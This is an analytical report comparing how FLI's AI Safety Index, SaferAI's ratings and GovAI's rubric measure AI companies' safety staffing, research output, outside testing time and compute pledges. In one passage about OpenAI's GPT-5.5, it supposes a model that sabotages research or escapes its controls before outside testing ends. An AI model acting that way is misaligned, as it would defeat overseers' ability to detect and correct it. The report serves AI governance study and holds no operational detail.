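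On balance, the drafters were right to drop these targets. The elicitation indicators were too ambiguous to apply, and the draft gave no evidence for choosing 10% over 5% or 20%. Their objections are a weaker reason not to collect the figures at all. Without setting a pass mark, the Code could have asked each large company for its exploratory safety hours, its total research hours, the definitions it used, and the previous year's figures on the same definitions. Companies would still want to look good to the AI Office, but they would have no threshold to reach by relabelling a project, and a sudden change in the definitions would be visible.

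Google's paper suggested classifying models by bands or categories instead of precise counts, and the same could work for safety hours. A company might report that it spent between 5% and 10% of its research hours on exploratory safety work. This would reveal less to competitors and avoid false precision about work that is hard to classify, but a company near the edge of a band would again have a reason to adjust its definitions.

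## The FLI AI Safety Index: asking companies and grading the answers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks AI companies how many people work on safety. Of the nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), only the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, gave a number, which was "10+". FLI's reviewers had to judge the other companies' safety effort from indirect evidence, such as papers, grants and reports of outside tests.

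### How the index works

FLI published this edition, its fourth, in July 2026. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. They mostly used public material, including system cards, safety frameworks, research papers and news reports. In April they also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on subjects that companies seldom write about, such as whistleblowing rules and access for outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in both 2025 editions.

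Seven outside experts then graded the evidence. Most are academics, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. A reviewer gives each company one letter grade per domain and decides how much each indicator counts, because FLI sets no fixed weights. Not every reviewer grades every domain. FLI converts the letters into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

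Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C). Meta scored 1.32 (D+), Z.ai 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87 (both D-). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with scores between 0.33 and 0.65. The lowest marks were for Existential Safety, which covers how companies prepare for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company got more than a D+ in that category, and six of the nine failed.

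FLI lists OpenAI's overall grade as C in its results table but as C+ in the text beside it. The C fits how FLI grades the other companies. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), yet FLI gives Anthropic a C+, so it apparently rounds scores down to the next grade.

### Indicators that stand in for resources

No indicator in the index measures a company's safety budget, its safety headcount or the share of compute it devotes to safety, though several contain clues about these resources. FLI chose indicators for which it could find evidence of real differences between companies, and companies rarely publish resource figures. It cites spending on protecting model weights as an example of something critical that it cannot assess.

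| Domain | Number of indicators | Closest it comes to safety resources |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Outside testing before release, including how long it lasted; trials with human participants |
| Current Harms | 9 | Nothing specific |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Risk governance, including who allocates resources |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Published safety research; support for outside researchers |
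| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Nothing specific |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Whether the company returned FLI's survey |

FLI's risk governance criteria, which it borrows from SaferAI, are mostly about who makes decisions. Anthropic's policy makes one executive responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". Meta's framework requires its Chief AI Officer to ensure that the director in charge of risk has enough human, financial and computational resources, wording that closely follows the EU Code. Both companies promise resources in writing, but neither specifies an amount. The reviewers slightly raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud because both have dedicated safety teams. Alibaba Cloud had not returned the survey, so it got the same credit as Z.ai without giving a number.

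The index gives its clearest dollar figures for support of outside researchers. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. FLI credits Google DeepMind with a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, though FLI's link leads to an outside website's grants page, not to Google. Anthropic funds outside fellows for four months of safety research with mentors from its staff, and it usually gives other safety researchers $1,000 in credits to use its models. FLI records no total for either programme. It found no grant programme for safety research at the other six companies.

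All of this money goes to outsiders, and OpenAI could give away $7.5 million while either expanding or shrinking its own safety teams. In its survey answers, OpenAI also mentions that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". The foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. OpenAI does not say how much of that billion will go to resilience and how much to curing diseases, so readers can learn almost nothing about spending on severe risks from the largest sum in the survey.

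Outside testing is harder to interpret. A company that pays outside evaluators is spending money on safety, but FLI's reviewers consider payment a threat to the evaluators' independence and criticised both Google DeepMind and OpenAI on this point. Google DeepMind said in the survey that it pays evaluators for their time, regardless of their conclusions. The reviewers' concern is reasonable, since an evaluator may hope for another contract, but it means that a company could spend more on outside testing and get a lower grade.

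Running an expensive test can be better evidence of a company's effort than making a promise. A human uplift trial measures how much better people do at a dangerous task, such as working out how to reconstruct a virus, when a model helps them. These trials are expensive because researchers have to recruit participants, often with specialist knowledge, and supervise their work. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7, and FLI found none for any of the nine flagship models it examined. Companies may have been saving time and money, and Anthropic may also have thought that its Opus 4.6 results were still a good enough guide.

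The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sometimes draws conclusions about staffing without any figures. Its July 2025 *AI Safety Index* urged OpenAI to "Rebuild lost safety team capacity", although OpenAI had given FLI no staff numbers. The 2026 edition finds "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which had told FLI a year earlier that it had four safety staff. Without a new survey response from xAI, readers cannot tell whether the team has since grown or disappeared.

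### Counting safety papers

The indicator on technical safety research comes closest to measuring the work inside a company. FLI counts publications that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from people misusing AI or from models that pursue the wrong goals. The subjects include interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, ways for people to supervise highly capable models, and experiments in which researchers deliberately create a misbehaving model to study it. FLI excludes system cards, research that mainly makes models more capable, and papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

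Most of the list comes from an independent tracker that Zach Stein-Perlman compiled up to July 2025 for AI Lab Watch, a website that follows companies' safety practices. FLI added papers up to 31 May 2026 and did its own research on Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
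| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2026 figures cover only five months. Anthropic published eight papers in that time, a pace that would give about 19 over a full year, close to its 20 in 2025. Google DeepMind's pace would give about 17, nearly twice as many as in 2025. With numbers this small, two or three papers finished a week earlier or later could change either comparison.

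Paper counts are a poor guide to staff numbers because companies publish different shares of their work. Suppose one company has 100 safety researchers but publishes ten papers a year, because most of the researchers build safeguards that the company wants to keep secret from attackers. Another has 30 safety researchers and publishes 20 papers a year. A ranking by papers would put the company with fewer researchers on top.

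Z.ai, for example, says it has at least ten technical safety staff, but it has no papers on the list. Its Safety Center works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), which is more likely to produce software than papers. xAI had four safety staff in mid-2025 and no papers either. These are the only two companies that gave FLI a staff number in the last three editions. Because neither has any papers on the list, nobody can use their answers to work out how many researchers produced Anthropic's 46.

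The counting rules also favour some kinds of work. A team that spends three months testing whether a model could help build a weapon may describe its results only in a system card, which does not count. OpenAI launched a blog in December 2025 to share safety research in progress, so some of its teams may now write a series of short posts instead of a paper. A study that took 40 people a year counts the same as one that took two people a month.

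The reviewers do not seem to rely heavily on the paper totals. Google DeepMind has 12 more papers than OpenAI but a lower grade for Existential Safety, D against D+. This caution is sensible, because the gap could easily come from different publishing habits. A count of zero is more informative, because if a large developer has published no safety research since the start of 2023, it either does very little or shares none of it. Either way, outside researchers cannot build on its work.

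### The question about staff

FLI's survey asks about the staff behind the papers. It asks any company with teams that focus mainly on technical safety research for each team's name, mission and "approximate number of full-time equivalent technical staff". Technical staff means researchers and research engineers, and the company should count each person once, under their main team.

In 2026, OpenAI named the leaders of its safety research, Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese, and listed eight subteams and projects. Anthropic mentioned alignment science (research on making models pursue the goals people intend), interpretability, its frontier red team and safeguards, "and more". Meta named a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. None of the three gave a number, and Google DeepMind left the answer blank.

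The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) of December 2025 and the edition before it asked the same question.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Declined as confidential | 20 to 30 | 10+ |
| xAI | 4 | Blank | No survey |
| OpenAI | Subjects, no number | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| Anthropic | No survey | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
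| Google DeepMind | No survey | Blank | Blank |
| Meta | No survey | No survey | Teams, no number |

Z.ai's safety staff probably did not halve in seven months, although its two answers give that impression. "10+" is a minimum, so it would still be true if 25 people worked on safety. The two answers also cover different teams. In December, Z.ai included its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, but in 2026 it counted only its Safety Center. Post-training is the stage at which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text, and much of that work is meant to make the model useful.

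The list of teams in OpenAI's answers grew from seven items in December to eight in July. The new item was Preparedness, which is also OpenAI's name for its safety framework. The list doesn't show how many people, if any, the company hired for this work.

The question allows too many readings. Suppose 20 engineers each spend 60% of their time on a safety team and 40% on a product. They amount to 12 full-time equivalents, but a company that counts each person once under their main team could report 20. The survey also accepts work on immediate product safety and gives RLHF, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, as an example. Developers use RLHF to make models more helpful as well as safer, so a company could follow the instructions and still count either everyone who works on it or no one.

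FLI could get more useful answers by asking for full-time equivalents separately from the number of people, and for product safety separately from longer-term research. Neither change would help with companies that prefer not to answer. They may worry that competitors will recruit from a team once they know its size, or that a small number will look bad. xAI gained nothing visible by being candid in July 2025. It got an F for Existential Safety, as did OpenAI, which had given no number.

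### How long outside evaluators had

The survey also asks for the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to a model before its release. Companies choose from five answers, from less than one week to more than five weeks. In 2026, OpenAI (for GPT-5.5) and Google DeepMind (for Gemini 3.1 Pro) chose "more than two weeks". FLI takes this to mean between two and three weeks, since the next option was more than three. Anthropic and Meta gave no answer. The question did not apply to Z.ai, which said it had commissioned no outside testing.

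Two to three weeks is roughly 10 to 15 business days, fewer than the 20 in the EU Code's example, though that example also covers preparation and analysis.

The bigger problem is that FLI asks only about the longest period. If a company gives one outside team 15 days and five others two days each, the teams have 25 team-days in total. The company's answer would be the same if all six teams had 15 days, for a total of 90 team-days. Press reports of much shorter tests at OpenAI could therefore be accurate without contradicting what OpenAI told FLI.

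Evaluators can also do less than their days of access suggest if the company limits how many requests they may send to the model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reported such limits, though these were higher than for ordinary customers. At 5,000 requests a day, for example, a test that needs 100,000 would take 20 days, longer than OpenAI or Google DeepMind allowed. Evaluators can run short of staff too. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

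OpenAI chose "more than two weeks" in all three editions. Google DeepMind chose "more than three weeks" in the December 2025 edition, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its longest test appears to have become shorter. Two innocent explanations are possible. Google DeepMind wrote in December that its testers had started before the launch and continued afterwards, so the earlier figure may include some time after release. It also regards Gemini 3.1 Pro as an update rather than a new flagship model, and an update may need less testing. Two other companies gave longer times in December, one of them more than five weeks.

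A test that finishes before a model's public release can still be too late to guard against risks from its use inside the company. OpenAI told FLI that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after many teams at the company had begun using it. If the model had been likely to sabotage research or escape its controls, the outside evaluators would have found out after it had the opportunity to do so.

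Across the three editions, companies returned 13 surveys, which contained eight answers to the access question but only three staff numbers. Testing time may be less sensitive. The access question also offers ranges, and companies may find it easier to tick "more than two weeks" than to write down an exact figure. FLI could easily test this second explanation in the next edition by offering ranges for staff, such as 10 to 49 or 50 to 199.

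### How much a resource figure could change a grade

A company that wants a better grade has little reason to reveal its staff numbers. If the reviewers weighted every indicator in a domain equally, one extra grade point on the research indicator, from a C to a B, would raise the Existential Safety score by a quarter of a point, because that domain has four indicators. Existential Safety is one of six domains, so the overall score would rise by 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24, or about 0.04. Even going from an F to an A would add only 0.17, which is less than the 0.27 gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

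Returning the survey would count for even less. It is one of ten indicators in Information Sharing, so each grade point on it would add 1/60, or about 0.02. The indicator records whether a company submitted the survey, and Google DeepMind submitted its survey with the staff question left blank.

The weights could be very different, because FLI leaves them to the reviewers. If every reviewer based the Existential Safety grade entirely on research, one grade point would be worth 1/6, or 0.17. But companies do not know the weights in advance. A safety director who proposed publishing the team's size could promise executives only a small and uncertain benefit, while the executives could easily foresee bad press if the number was low.

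Very small differences can still change a letter grade. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, and its grade fell from C+ to C. The drop of 0.03 is smaller than the effect of one grade point on one Existential Safety indicator in the example above. FLI also added two indicators to Current Harms between the two editions, and the panel changed, with two of the eight reviewers leaving and one joining. OpenAI's lower grade is therefore very weak evidence that its safety work got worse, and no evidence that its safety resources shrank.

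### What FLI cannot check

FLI says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. If Z.ai had three safety staff instead of at least ten, FLI would not find out unless a journalist or an employee revealed it first. The assumption is in tension with one of the index's main findings, that companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

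The survey appendix contains at least one mistake. It lists the same explanation of minor changes to "3.1 Pro", a Google model, under both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The question was whether the company had released the same version of the model that it tested, so OpenAI's answer is unclear. Readers can catch this error because the text names another company's product, but they couldn't tell if someone had typed a staff number into the wrong column.

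FLI also admits that it has trouble telling a company with poor safety practices from one that is merely secretive. For example, a company with 200 safety researchers that publishes nothing and ignores the survey will look much like a company with none. FLI uses the survey to fill the gaps, but this works only for companies that reply, and the four that did not reply in 2026 include the three with the lowest overall scores. Those three may deserve their scores, but part of the difference between them and Anthropic reflects how much each company discloses, and the index cannot show how large that part is.

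The same difficulty affects comparisons between countries. In July 2025, FLI conceded that it was judging Chinese companies by norms of self-governance and information-sharing that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It now gives reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain. One voluntary Chinese standard, for example, covers whether a company's leaders allocate enough resources to managing AI risks. These summaries may help reviewers judge DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud more fairly, but reviewers can't learn from them what either company spends.

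### An advocacy group as examiner

FLI is not a neutral examiner, because it campaigns on AI policy. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. The index's indicators include whether a company has endorsed that statement and how it responds to proposed safety laws. FLI also recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind restore their earlier commitments to pause. A company with a very large safety team could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with FLI about policy.

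The direct effect on the scores is probably small. If all indicators were weighted equally, a grade point on the superintelligence indicator would add about 0.02 to the overall score, the same as a grade point for returning the survey. The choice of reviewers matters more, because they decide the weights. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's defence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Another, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the summary page of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

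FLI responds to such concerns mainly through its procedures. It says it chose reviewers who had expertise and no conflicts of interest. It leaves all the grading to them, gives them written standards for each grade, and publishes the evidence they used. These are real safeguards, and a panel without strong opinions about AI risk would probably have to exclude many of the people who know most about it. But FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so a C in a domain could mean that every reviewer chose a C or that half chose a B and half a D. FLI could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone, so readers could see how much the result depends on who was on the panel.

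This objection applies less to the survey answers than to the grades, because the companies wrote the answers themselves. A reader who distrusts FLI's judgment can still see from the appendix that OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects and did not say how many people work in them. But FLI's reputation could affect which companies answer. A company that regards FLI as a political opponent has good reason to expect FLI to use a low staff number in its next campaign.

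## The SaferAI ratings: scoring what safety frameworks promise

SaferAI scores the promises in companies' published safety frameworks and does not survey the companies. A company that leaves a practice out of its framework gets zero for it. Four of SaferAI's 65 criteria cover staffing, time or compute in some form, but none requires a company to state how many safety staff it has or how much it spends. Companies have scored 75% or more on two of those four without giving a figure.

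### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI's researchers explain the method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). They assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Their criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, because regulators and investors may expect similar assurance from AI companies. They call the criteria an aspirational benchmark and expect such a young industry to score low.

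The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including unfamiliar ones. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which test results should make it act. Risk treatment covers safeguards, security and monitoring. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can object and who checks the work.

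Each criterion has a short checklist, and a company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on it. A score of 0% means that the company doesn't mention the practice, and 50% means that it gives decent information with important gaps. A firm promise such as "we will" scores higher than a discretionary one such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two colleagues checked the results for consistency. They produced 780 scores, one for each of the 65 criteria at each of the twelve companies. They published their reasoning for each score, along with the passages they relied on and suggestions for improvement.

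The ratings are better understood as scores for written commitments, because the researchers read only documents and could not see what a company had implemented. The definitions of the higher scores are misleading on this point. A score of 90% is defined as "Implementation appears complete, robust, and mature". Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) accordingly explained 100% as meaning that a company had carried out its measures in an exemplary way.

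### The scores and what has changed

| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Best existing commitments combined | 51% | 75% |

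The last row shows what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve has made on each criterion. For example, it would adopt Anthropic's commitment on an executive risk officer, G42's on a management risk committee and OpenAI's or Naver's on a board committee. That score is nearly three times the median of 18%. Companies outside the leading five developers hold the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the others could learn from them, but also that a company with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

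These scores come from a 2026 revision of the paper. An appendix table still lists 35% for Anthropic and 52% for the combined best commitments, apparently from an earlier version. G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also each score one point lower in the main text than in that table. Some individual scores differ much more. For example, xAI gets 75% in the table and 25% in the text for assigning an owner to each risk. Given these discrepancies, the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is not meaningful.

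SaferAI had changed its method more substantially after its first ratings in 2024. It originally graded companies out of five, with scores above four counting as "strong". *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, its post about those ratings, reported that every company was far from that level. SaferAI originally considered all public documents, including system cards and research papers. It now reads only the frameworks, because they contain lasting commitments and because companies that publish a lot would otherwise have an advantage. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out some evidence of actual work. For example, Anthropic's 2022 research on searching its models for unfamiliar dangers no longer counts unless the company promises such searches in its framework.

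The highest score, 34%, also belongs to a policy that is no longer in force. SaferAI finished scoring version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, before Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main argument was that the danger from AI depends on what all frontier developers do, so it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

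### Governance criteria that touch resources

Governance has 20 criteria, most of which do not concern resources. Four concern decision-making, namely whether the company names an owner for each risk, has a management risk committee, sets rules for releasing or stopping a model, and plans its response to incidents. Two more cover oversight by the board and by bodies outside it, and three cover what the company tells the public, other companies and governments. Others cover tracking risks, reporting them to senior management, leaders' public commitment to safety, and whistleblowing. A company could satisfy many of these by giving existing staff new duties.

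The other seven describe work that someone has to be paid to do.

| Criterion | Share of overall score | Examples of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer "with sufficient resources" | 0.8% | Anthropic 75%, Cohere 25%, OpenAI 0% |
| Committee advising management on risk | 0.8% | OpenAI 90%, Meta 25%, Anthropic 10% |
| People who can challenge management | 0.8% | OpenAI 50%, Anthropic 25%, Google DeepMind 0% |
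| Central risk function | 0.8% | NVIDIA 50%, Naver 25%, Anthropic 0% |
| Internal audit | 2.5% | Microsoft 50%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 0% |
| External auditors | 2.5% | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |
| Risk culture | 0.8% | NVIDIA 75%, Anthropic 50%, Meta 0% |

Only the criterion on the risk officer mentions staffing. Its checklist requires the officer to "have the relevant staffing to execute on their responsibilities". Anthropic scored 75% because its policy gave a Responsible Scaling Officer duties that included overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". SaferAI was concerned that the officer might be making risk decisions as well as checking them, but it did not mark Anthropic down for not saying how many people worked for the officer. Cohere scored 25% for delegating risk management to its Chief Scientist.

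One SaferAI criterion is whether a company has a central risk function, a team that coordinates all of its risk management. NVIDIA scored 50% for describing risk management teams with the power and knowledge to step in, though it didn't give their size. Anthropic scored 0%, although it told FLI that it has several safety teams. The zero may be correct, since a group that studies how models work is not a risk department, but it shows that this criterion can't be used as a substitute for a headcount.

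OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence about a model's abilities and recommends what to do next. The company scored only 50% on challenging management, because its leaders can make decisions without the group. SaferAI looks for an advisory committee with risk expertise and regular meetings, so a committee of full-time specialists and one whose members spend an hour a month on it could both qualify.

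The two audit criteria carry the most weight. Microsoft scored 50% for making its framework subject to "independent internal audit". G42 scored 90% on external auditors, partly for promising "annual external audits". Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. SaferAI's checklist for external auditors covers their independence and whether they have enough access, but not how much time they will have, so an annual audit could last two days or two months.

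Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. G42 came third overall and had the best scores for external audits and for a management risk committee. It may have earned those scores, and readers can check the published reasoning, but a company has an obvious advantage when the organization that rates its framework also helped write it.

Promises about risk culture come closer to committing staff time, because the promised activities take people away from other work. NVIDIA promised regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger, and Anthropic promised compulsory security training. OpenAI included safety drills in an early version of its Preparedness Framework but later removed them. SaferAI scored OpenAI 10% on risk culture.

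### Time and compute in the other dimensions

The most direct requirements on resources are in risk identification. Two criteria, one for the company's own team and one for outsiders, cover open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has defined in advance. The checklist for each requires detail on "the resources, time and access" that the team receives and an explanation of why this is adequate. Together the two criteria are worth 5% of the overall score, six times as much as the risk officer criterion.

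No company scored above 10% on either. A full answer could be short. For example, a company could write that six people spend four weeks looking for unfamiliar dangers in each new model, and that it chose four weeks because earlier teams found almost nothing new after the third week. OpenAI's early framework promised a "dedicated workstream" for new kinds of risk. The company has since removed that promise and now scores 0%, although its staff may still be doing the work.

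Compute appears in a criterion on elicitation, which is worth 1.5% of the overall score. SaferAI wants companies to show that they try as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a likely attacker would, and it lists the amount of compute used for fine-tuning as one useful detail. Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75% on this criterion without giving specific numbers. Even if a compute figure had raised them to 100%, their overall scores would have risen by less than 0.4 points.

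No criterion mentions a safety budget. The checklists include staffing, time and compute, but SaferAI doesn't set a minimum for any of them or require figures for a good score.

### Promised staff and real staff

Suppose a company called Alder promises a chief risk officer with "all necessary staff", a central risk team, specialists who can challenge management, an internal audit department and annual external audits. In practice, the officer also runs the legal department and has one analyst, who is the entire risk team and also does the internal audits. The external auditors come for two days a year.

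Another company, Birch, has a full-time risk officer with a team of 40, including specialists who regularly challenge management. It also employs six internal auditors and pays an outside firm for two months of work a year. Birch mentions none of this in its framework.

Birch gets 0% on all five relevant criteria. If SaferAI gives Alder 75% on each, Alder gains about 5.6 points, because the five criteria are worth 7.5% of the overall score. If Birch has the median score of 18% and the frameworks are otherwise equally good, Alder scores nearly 24%, level with G42 in third place.

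Birch could close the gap by adding a page to its framework, without hiring anyone, and Alder could dismiss its only analyst and keep its score.

Real companies also break written promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They accept that their method can overrate a company like Alder and underrate one like Birch, and that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without an independent audit.

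Different proxies can also rank companies in opposite orders. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings because it makes more explicit commitments about modelling risks and monitoring released models. But FLI counts 40 safety papers from Google DeepMind and nine from Meta. Google DeepMind may well have more safety researchers than Meta, but the two companies' safety frameworks don't show this.

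A written promise is still some evidence, since a company that describes its risk team in detail probably has one. A score of 0% is weaker evidence that a company lacks something. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for a risk officer, but some of them may employ one without mentioning it.

### SaferAI's defence of scoring documents

Stelling and colleagues reply that companies should make these commitments in public. In their view, frameworks are supposed to create accountability, including the legal liability that may worry a company considering a detailed promise. They cite California's SB 53, under which a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. On this argument, Birch deserves its low score because it has promised nothing that anyone could hold it to, and could halve its risk team next year without breaking a commitment.

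Fixed criteria also make weakened promises easier to see. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". Anthropic relaxed its security standard for dangerous models a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, which had to meet that standard. For all three companies, SaferAI either lowered the scores on the affected criteria or gave the change as a reason for not scoring them higher. Such changes can reduce the resources a company needs, since it takes fewer people to meet a lower standard.

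Written commitments can also weaken the objection that a practice is unrealistic. When G42 promises annual external audits, other developers find it harder to argue that no AI company could commit to them.

There is a convincing case for comparing promises, but whether the case for enforcing them holds depends on their wording. Under SB 53, a minimum number of staff would be much easier to enforce than Alder's "all necessary staff", yet SaferAI's risk officer criterion gives no explicit credit for stating a number. SaferAI could fix this by reserving scores above 50% for companies that state a minimum or explain how they decide what is sufficient.

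Stelling and colleagues similarly conclude that the frameworks as a whole are better suited to helping companies develop their own risk management than to letting outsiders hold those companies to account.

### Why agreement with the FLI index proves little

In the Safety Frameworks domain of its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. SaferAI ranks these five companies in the same order, except that it puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind.

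This is not independent confirmation, because FLI borrowed its criteria from SaferAI and both organisations draw on the companies' own frameworks. The four indicators in FLI's domain are the same four dimensions that SaferAI uses: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. If the criteria leave something out, such as Alder's reliance on a single analyst, FLI's reviewers and SaferAI's researchers will probably both miss it.

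FLI's panel assigns its own grades and had newer documents than SaferAI, including version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so its rating is not a copy of SaferAI's. When the two agree, readers can be more confident that SaferAI's researchers did not misread a framework, but they have no more evidence that the company has the staff to follow it. The overlap affects only one of FLI's six domains. The evidence in the other five, such as outside tests and safety research, is more independent of SaferAI.

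The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 newsletter, *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?*, featured both the institute's new index and SaferAI's ratings. The two share some evidence about safety frameworks, which a casual reader could easily miss. Treating them as separate findings would count that evidence twice.

### The GovAI rubric

A broader rubric from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in 2024, has seven criteria that graders would mark from A to F. They did not use it to grade any companies. Stelling and colleagues built on their arguments for public assessment but considered criteria such as "robustness" too general, because a company with a poor grade would not know which practices to change.

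SaferAI's checklists are more useful for that purpose. If a company scores 0% on internal audit, it knows what is missing and can look at Microsoft's wording for an example. Others can also check the score against the quoted passage, whereas two graders might disagree about robustness for reasons that are hard to compare.

But detailed checklists are easier to satisfy with words alone. Alder can go through SaferAI's criteria and add a sentence for each. A grader judging whether the whole framework was robust would be freer to ask how a risk officer with another full-time job could keep all those promises, and to give a low grade if the framework didn't explain how. Birch would still do badly, because a grader cannot give credit for a team the framework never mentions.

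Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that does well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics too. Graders could test this by applying GovAI's rubric to the same twelve frameworks without seeing SaferAI's scores. Matching results would support the expectation better than the agreement with FLI does, because the criteria would be different. They would still be evidence only about the documents, and finding out how many people work on the promises would require looking inside the companies.

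## OpenAI's compute pledge and reports of short testing times

In 2024 and 2025, people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models told reporters that safety work there got far fewer resources than the company's promises implied. The first reports were about OpenAI's pledge to give safety research 20% of its compute. Later ones were about testing time, which had reportedly shrunk from months to days. Outsiders have since learned more about testing time than about compute, because outside evaluators know when their own work began and ended.

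### What OpenAI pledged in July 2023

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it promised that, during the following four years, it would devote to this problem 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, would lead the team. They planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. Anthropic's caveat that safety research needs relatively little compute therefore applies less to this team than to most.

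Nobody could calculate the pledged amount without making assumptions. For example, "secured" might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The words "secured to date" also fixed the base at what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledge would not grow with the company. Suppose OpenAI had 10,000 chips then and doubled the number every year. By July 2026 it would have 80,000, and a fifth of the original 10,000 would be 2.5% of the total.

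The schedule was just as unclear. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. With 10,000 chips, the team would get 2,000 in the first year under the first reading, 500 under the second, and 100 or 200 under the third.

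| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 2,000 chips | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% every year | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,700 |

The first reading provides four times as much compute as either of the others. The third would also take only a small share of a growing company's compute, because 1,700 chips would be about 2% of the 80,000 it had by the fourth year.

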